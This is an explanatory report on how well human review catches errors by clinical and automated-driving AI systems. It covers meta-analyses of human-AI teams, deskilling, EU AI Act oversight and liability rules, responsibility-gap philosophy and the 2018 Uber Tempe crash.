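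The incident was part of a series. Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, a month before the exchange with the assistant, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

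### Reviewers who are less accurate than the model

Experiments have found that people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) returned to the question with newer, generative systems, drawing on 420 papers.

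| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations. The second row matters more to a hospital deciding whether a reviewer makes a model safer. In the 2026 analysis, that row is based on only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the analysis, and the human checks on their work were small.

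How well people and AI perform together depends a lot on which is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments on two tasks, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

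| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a real hotel review from a fake has little basis for overruling the software. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

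Such a gap may now exist in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. All the cases were simulated. In the 2025 version of the test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of the case, and another model reveals each further finding only on request.

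EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The comparison was with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and involved no real patients or treatment.

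If one of these physicians reviews the system's diagnoses on the difficult cases, they must both reject a wrong diagnosis and find the right one to correct an error. A physician who rejects half of the wrong diagnoses and then finds the right one 36% of the time corrects only 18% of the errors. Review would then raise overall accuracy only if the physician changed fewer than 3.7% of the right diagnoses to wrong ones. This estimate is generous, since the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average for the physician too.

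A physician who is no better at diagnosis than the system might still catch a dangerous treatment plan or notice that the system has the wrong patient's blood test. But a hospital could not reasonably claim that this physician's signature confirms the diagnosis.

An earlier randomised trial of 50 physicians, described by Sánchez, found a similar gap on written cases. Physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

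### Errors that no single case reveals

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can catch an error only if that case contains some sign of it. A nurse can notice an outdated temperature reading, a dose ten times too high or a patient who looks much sicker than their score indicates. But staff could not have learned from any single patient how many cases the sepsis model described earlier was missing.

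The choice of what a model predicts can cause errors of this kind. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 49,618 people to audit a program that selected patients for extra care. Sánchez explains that the program used past health spending as a measure of illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

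A doctor reviewing one of those patients would have seen a score that fitted the patient's spending history. The program was doing what its developers had trained it to do, and only a comparison across thousands of patients exposed the problem. Ward staff cannot make such comparisons, so the hospital or the provider has to make them.

### Ironies of automation

Human review also depends on skills that the automation may erode. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how an operator whose job is mostly automated stops practising the routine work but has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. The rest of the time, the operator has to watch a system that seldom fails, a tiring task that people do badly. The operator therefore needs more training than before, although the employer may have bought the automation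 to save on skilled staff.

Bainbridge also recognised that if an organisation uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot reliably judge whether a particular decision is right. MAI-DxO now raises the same difficulty.

Evidence from colonoscopy suggests that skill can fade quickly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software that marks suspicious spots on the screen can help. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors using it found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

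In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before four Polish centres introduced the software with 648 unassisted procedures from the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. According to Sánchez, their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the drop.

The study was not randomised, so the patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. It also covers only three months after the change, and the loss might not last. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a Norwegian trial, notes that evidence on the long-term effects is scarce and that studies of ordinary practice have raised doubts about whether the software helps as much as the early trials suggested.

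If the effect is real, a hospital cannot measure the share of errors its staff catch once and assume it will stay the same. Reviewers who caught half of a model's errors in the first month might catch fewer after a year of relying on it, even if the model has not changed.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act gives human oversight its own article. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

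- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements mostly concern what the overseer is able to do. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and specifies no test for measuring it. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

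A stop button also requires a safe state for the system to stop in. A car waiting behind a school bus is already in a safe state, but a pump delivering a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure may not have one. A model that only displays a score takes no action that an operator could stop, and its most dangerous failure may be a missed alert.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Adding a second reviewer catches more errors but also blocks more correct answers. The reviewer described earlier catches 50% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct answers. If two such reviewers work independently and either can reject a match, they catch 75% of errors and wrongly override 5.9% of correct answers. With a model that is wrong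 5% of the time, the total error rises from 5.35% with one reviewer to 6.9% with two. That increase may be acceptable if a false match could lead to an arrest. The second reviewer catches fewer additional errors if both people tend to miss the same ones.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can often get around by having someone click a button. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

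Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what policies that require human review expect of them. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several US jurisdictions, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. The policies may then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and letting its vendor and buyer shift responsibility to the human reviewer.

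Instead, Green wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. This puts the burden on the organisation that chooses the system, which has more time and information than a nurse on a night shift. Some of Green's evidence is more encouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors, so oversight may work better for some tasks than others, and a hospital has to test it on its own tasks.

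The aviation regulator EASA (2026) took a similar view in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, writing that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The paper suggests that authorities ask whether a person can realistically perform the expected role in both normal and abnormal operations.

EASA also says that a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such checks, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Applied to hospitals, this rule would prevent a common inconsistency, in which a hospital justifies light testing of a model by saying that nurses check every recommendation, but gives them too many patients to do those checks.

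### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to limit over-reliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses first, but doesn't present this as a proven remedy. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others that slow people down, including a forced wait. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance on a system's wrong advice about healthy meals, compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

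A 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues was less encouraging. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first raised both $q$ and $r$ in the formula, so whether it reduces errors depends on the model's error rate. It did not slow the radiologists down, but they had to examine every image anyway. A nurse who could otherwise accept a score at a glance would need much longer to judge first.

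Having the nurse make an assessment before seeing the model's score also leaves evidence for a later review. If the log contains the nurse's own assessment from 01:58 and the model's score from 02:00, a panel can see whether the score changed the nurse's mind.

### Sending only some cases to people

Review is more efficient when people concentrate on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and 30 of them are among the 100 recommendations with the lowest confidence. The reviewer described earlier, checking only those 100, corrects 15 errors and introduces about two. The error rate falls to 3.7%, compared with 5% for the model alone and 5.35% when the same person reviews everything.

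On the invented ward, the hospital could send every score between 0.15 and 0.25 to a doctor. A doctor would then have reviewed the patient who scored 0.18, if one was available at 02:00. But nobody would check the other 900 recommendations, which include 20 confident errors. A stale reading or a faulty sensor can produce a confident wrong score, so the hospital needs separate checks on the data.

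The best evidence for dividing human attention this way comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two arms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first estimated the risk, and the highest-risk mammograms went to two radiologists and the rest to one. These radiologists could also see the software's marks.

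Screening with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm, and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the software arm, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. At least one human read every mammogram, so the trial does not support leaving the low-risk ones to software alone.

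### Drills with planted errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely occur. In laboratory experiments published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A nurse checking a model that is seldom wrong faces the same problem. In later experiments by the same group, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback improved detection when targets became rare again, but also led to more false alarms.

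Drills can use a model's own errors in the same way. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated fault-finding aid. Some saw the aid fail during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, but were still at risk of following wrong advice.

A hospital could run such drills on stored cases, or insert wrong recommendations into live work and reveal them before anyone acts. Live drills are more realistic but riskier, because a nurse might prioritize the wrong patient before the correction arrives, or start to dismiss real warnings as tests.

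Drills also let a hospital measure $q$ instead of guessing it. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 wrong recommendations. If ten in every 1,000 recommendations of routine observation are wrong, ordinary work would produce that many errors only after about 9,600 recommendations, and some of the errors would harm patients before anyone counted them. On a ward with 30 nurses, planting three or four errors for each nurse would give enough data to estimate the ward's average, but far too little to judge any one nurse.

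## Who must answer for the harm

Suppose the review panel in the invented case has established that the score used a six-hour-old temperature, that a rerun with a fresh reading gives 0.24, and that the nurse had 12 patients. The panel still has to decide who must answer for the death, and to whom.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody who must answer for the harm. Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which no person is responsible.

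1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual supplies this knowledge by describing what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator answers for the result. If it doesn't, the manufacturer does.
3. A learning machine takes its rules from data and may keep changing them in use, so no manual can describe what it will do in every situation.
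4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have foreseen or prevented a particular harmful act, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns the building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias doubts that human supervision can close the responsibility gap, because people can't usefully supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them. He adds that a hospital with enough experts to check every diagnosis a machine made would not need the machine.

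Many hospital models don't learn in use, because the company fixes their parameters before selling them. The part of Matthias's argument about machines that keep changing doesn't apply to these models. But nobody can reliably foresee what even a fixed network will do with a new patient's readings, so his argument still partly applies.

How far a model's opacity excuses the people who use it depends on what they have to foresee. The owner of a lorry with worn brakes doesn't know at which junction they will fail, but still answers for the crash. A hospital that buys DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest, can learn from the trial by Park and colleagues that about a third of cardiac arrests on the wards came without an alert. The hospital can't tell which patients the system will miss, but it can decide how often nurses check patients with low risk scores.

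Matthias rejects statistics of this kind as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee against an error. That is true of any individual error, but someone who knows the error rate can still be responsible for how they prepared for it. Matthias also accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning.

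Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to people who choose to use unpredictable systems. A commander who knowingly sends such a system on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. So can a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, pointing out that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as judging their character, asking for their reasons and imposing sanctions. At least some of these remain possible when nobody could have foreseen the particular harm.

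These replies work well when somebody made a poor choice, but they don't settle the case of a hospital that tested the model, staffed the ward properly and warned its nurses, and where a patient still died. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that nobody may be culpable in such a case, just as a bridge can collapse after its builders took every reasonable precaution. They require that the risk be as low as technology allows and that no group bear an unfair share of it.

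Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps of this kind are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller's test lets engineers decide how much safety is feasible. They compare this with medical negligence, where courts have gradually stopped letting doctors alone define reasonable care.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias describes only one of four gaps.

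| Gap | What is missing | Example on the invented ward |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | Everyone acted reasonably, but the patient died |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | The nurse can't tell the family why the score was low |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to a public forum | The hospital sends the coroner to the company, which claims a trade secret |
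| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able and willing to do it | The company leaves the threshold to the hospital, and the hospital assumes the company has tested it |

The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Better explanations might help the nurse talk to the family, but they would not make anyone test the threshold. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that explainable AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for responsibility. An explanation may come only after the harm and make sense only to a few experts, and a manager can answer for choosing a system that nobody can explain.

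Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems for "meaningful human control". Among other conditions, this requires that for each relevant action of the system, at least one person both understands what the system can and can't do and recognises that they may rightly have to answer for it. On the ward, an engineer at the company might understand the model but feel no responsibility for this patient, while the nurse feels responsible but doesn't understand the model. The hospital could appoint a senior clinician who knows what the model typically misses and has the power to change the threshold. The proposal is a sketch, and they leave open how well it would close responsibility gaps in practice.

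### The moral crumple zone

If nobody clearly deserves the blame, it may fall on whoever is nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

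One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. Many early accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' mistakes.

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible for the harm, while Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed. The first problem can lead to the second. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's suggestion that people who find no proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

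The idea has a limit, because an operator who takes other people's share of the blame can still be partly at fault. A fatal crash in Arizona is a good example, and investigators had an unusually complete record of it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash.

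The software classified each object around the car as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path partly from its earlier positions. But each time it changed an object's class, it stopped using those positions.

Suppose a person is 6 metres to the left of the car's path, and 4.6 metres from it a second later. The person is moving towards the path at 1.4 metres a second and will reach it in about another 3.3 seconds. If the software reclassifies the person between the two measurements, it has only one position and can't calculate any movement.

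The car's log shows this happening to Herzberg repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
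| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. An earlier correct prediction could have prevented the crash. About 50 metres remained when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. The car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on automatic braking, according to a rough calculation that ignores brake delays.

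The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second first, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It did not warn Vasquez when the wait began. After the wait, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

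The evidence about Vasquez was just as detailed. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators she had put her phone away and had been attending to the car's tablet. But her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip, and the tablet's data showed she had not touched it near the time of the crash.

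### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, state bodies told investigators that they had collected no information from self-driving companies to monitor safety.

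Several of Uber's decisions had left Vasquez as almost the only safeguard:

- In autumn 2017 the company cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.
- It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
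- It trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, though it had not designed its software to expect them.
- It filmed its operators but seldom checked the videos. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

In March 2019, eight months before the final report, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for the crash, and the company was never charged. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury divided responsibility between company and operator, as a jury later did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

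Vasquez was partly to blame. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But they described her long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the inattention that develops when people supervise a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. A company that relies on one person to stay alert through such a shift has to expect lapses, and Uber had few measures to catch them.

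The Tempe record was about as good as a review panel could hope for, and the engineers could trace the failure in it step by step. It supported findings against both the operator and the company, but only the operator faced a criminal court. This outcome is partly defensible, because a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier when one person watched a television show than when decisions are spread across a division of more than 1,000 people. But this difference in difficulty can also create a moral crumple zone without anyone hiding evidence.

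The investigation led Uber to change its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. The company also put a second person back in each car. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian.

### Product liability in the EU

A family can sometimes get compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. From 9 December 2026, EU countries are due to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, even if nobody was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

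The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after that date. If the ward bought its model in 2025, the family would probably have to rely on the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. For a newer model, a case might go like this:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
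2. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The family still has to show that the defect or the link is likely.
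4. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

One example of this difficulty in the directive's introductory text is having to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". So a company can no longer count on opacity to defeat a claim. The presumption that applies when evidence is lost or withheld also gives companies a strong reason to keep good logs.

But a model can miss some patients without being legally defective, because the test is whether it provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The stale temperature and the rerun would be much better evidence for the family than the miss itself. In most EU countries, the company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

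A family that wins on a presumption gets compensation, but may never learn why the model gave the low score. The directive also does not generally make a hospital liable for choosing a bad threshold or employing too few nurses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure from organisations using high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that their carelessness had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Negligence claims against hospitals therefore still depend on each country's own law.

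### The AI Act's dates and its right to explanation

The AI Act regulates systems before harm occurs, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Kind of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
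| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cooley explains that the main reason was that technical standards were late, and without them companies could not easily show that they complied. The regulation also moves most AI in machinery out of the Act's high-risk rules and leaves it to machinery law.

Models already on sale may stay exempt from the duties for much longer. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This avoids disrupting hospitals that rely on existing products, but it also gives companies a reason not to improve old designs when they should.

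Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

The right under Article 86 covers only the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, excluding systems for critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. Other laws can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The list includes systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients, but not an ordinary ward model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so the family in the invented case would probably not have this right. People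 may also struggle to use it before December 2027, when the duties for the high-risk systems on the list now start.

Where the right to an explanation does apply, it may yield very little information. A hospital could explain that the system scored the patient 0.18, that the alert threshold was 0.20 and that the nurse therefore continued routine observation. This would correctly describe the system's role but give no reason for the score.

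### Clinicians

National law determines whether the nurse was negligent. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted the same way. Since the House of Lords decided *Bolitho* in 1997, courts can reject professional opinion that has no logical basis. An English court would therefore consider what competent nurses do with a low score and whether that practice makes sense for a patient who looks unwell.

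An employer usually pays the damages for its staff's negligence, so the nurse would be unlikely to pay the family personally. But the nurse may still be blamed, and a professional regulator could end the nurse's career. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) usefully separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight.

The law may also push clinicians to follow or ignore AI for the wrong reasons. Nicholson Price and colleagues argued in 2019 that US doctors are safest from liability when they follow standard care, whatever the AI recommends. That discourages them from acting on unusual advice, even when it is right. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in short invented cases. Doctors who received AI advice to give standard care were judged more favourably if they accepted it. Rejecting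 AI advice to give non-standard care offered no similar protection. Juries may judge differently from survey respondents, but the results suggest that a nurse who overrides a reassuring score and turns out to be wrong may face a greater risk of liability than one who follows it.

### The UK commission

In September 2025 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. Its remit included how to distribute legal liability when patients are harmed, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety, as HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports.

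The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It wants regulation to cover each product throughout its life, as well as the health system around it, because AI products can change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to another. It also proposes authorising new models in stages, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. The recommendations are not law. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says the government will respond separately.

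The commission also recommends shared responsibility. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (Taylor, 2026), England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) welcomed this, along with the aim of establishing clear lines of accountability. The two aims can conflict. On the ward, the hospital and the company might both be responsible for checking that readings are recent, and each might assume that the other was doing it. Sharing responsibility works only if somebody writes down who does which part. For example, the company could have to flag old readings and the hospital to replace them.

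### Who has the evidence

Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The problem grows with the number of suppliers, as it would if the ward used a written-advice tool that a software company had built on another company's language model.

| Organisation | Evidence it is likely to hold | What it may have to explain |
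|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The chart, staffing and the nurse's actions | The patient's care, to the family and the coroner |
| Software company | Its instructions to the model, data processing and settings | The product's safety, to a regulator or court |
| Maker of the language model | The model, its training data and its update history | Usually nothing about this patient |
| Cloud company | Server and hardware logs | Usually nothing about this patient |

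Jankov and Piernot note that a company's logs often leave out the model version, the retrieved documents and the thresholds, so nobody may be able to tell which configuration produced an answer.

The Product Liability Directive only partly solves this. A court can order a defendant to disclose the evidence it has, but a software company can't hand over a version history it never received. The family may also be able to sue the maker of a defective component, if they can find out which one failed.

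Contracts could give whoever must answer for the harm access to the evidence. Before it starts using a system, a hospital can require notice of every update, access to logs after an incident, and the right to have an independent expert rerun the original version. The software company would need matching terms with its own suppliers, or it would be promising evidence it can't get. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is a good argument for requiring them by law.

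Contracts can also create a moral crumple zone before any harm occurs. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described clauses in US health software contracts that protected vendors from liability even when their products contributed to harm. The vendors reasoned that clinicians, as trained professionals, should notice the software's mistakes. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what an injured person may claim, but companies can still largely decide among themselves who bears the final cost.

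### Comparing the remedies

Strict liability is the best available remedy for compensating a family. It gives manufacturers a financial reason to prevent harm and doesn't require a scapegoat. But a rich company may treat the payments as a cost of business, and a settlement can end the case before anyone has to explain what went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability after a harm does not address risky conduct that has not yet caused one.

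Duties on deployers can apply before anyone is harmed. A hospital controls the alert threshold, the staffing and the response to alerts, so it makes sense to require it to justify and test them. The National Academies committee suggests reviewing plans for safety-critical AI the way ethics boards review experiments on people, before use and again as the work changes. Such a board might have asked Uber why it was removing the second operator. But a hospital can't test what its supplier won't show it. If the law puts most of the duties on hospitals and few on manufacturers, the hospital, instead of the nurse, can end up blamed for failures it had little control over.

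Independent investigators are best able to find out what happened, because they can gather evidence from every organisation involved and are not defending any of them. They traced the Tempe crash to the software, the operator, the company's management and the state. But they can't compensate a family or punish a company, and they handle relatively few cases. HSSIB has begun an investigation of AI tools that listen to hospital consultations and write notes, but a single death on a night shift would usually go to the hospital's own review and perhaps a coroner. The EU's AI Office can now compel some AI companies to provide information, but its task is to enforce the AI Act, and its new powers do not cover every hospital system.

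Investigators also need witnesses to speak openly, and people are less likely to do so if their words may be used against them in court. US law therefore bars the NTSB's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. Taken too far, this protection would force a victim's family to reconstruct the whole failure at its own expense. US rules reduce this problem by allowing courts to use investigators' separate factual reports, which leave out the Board's conclusions about the cause.

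A similar rule for hospitals could protect the nurse's interview but release the logs and the results of any reruns. The family could then use the 0.24 result in a claim against the company, and the nurse could use it before a professional regulator. Neither would have to persuade the company to run the model again.
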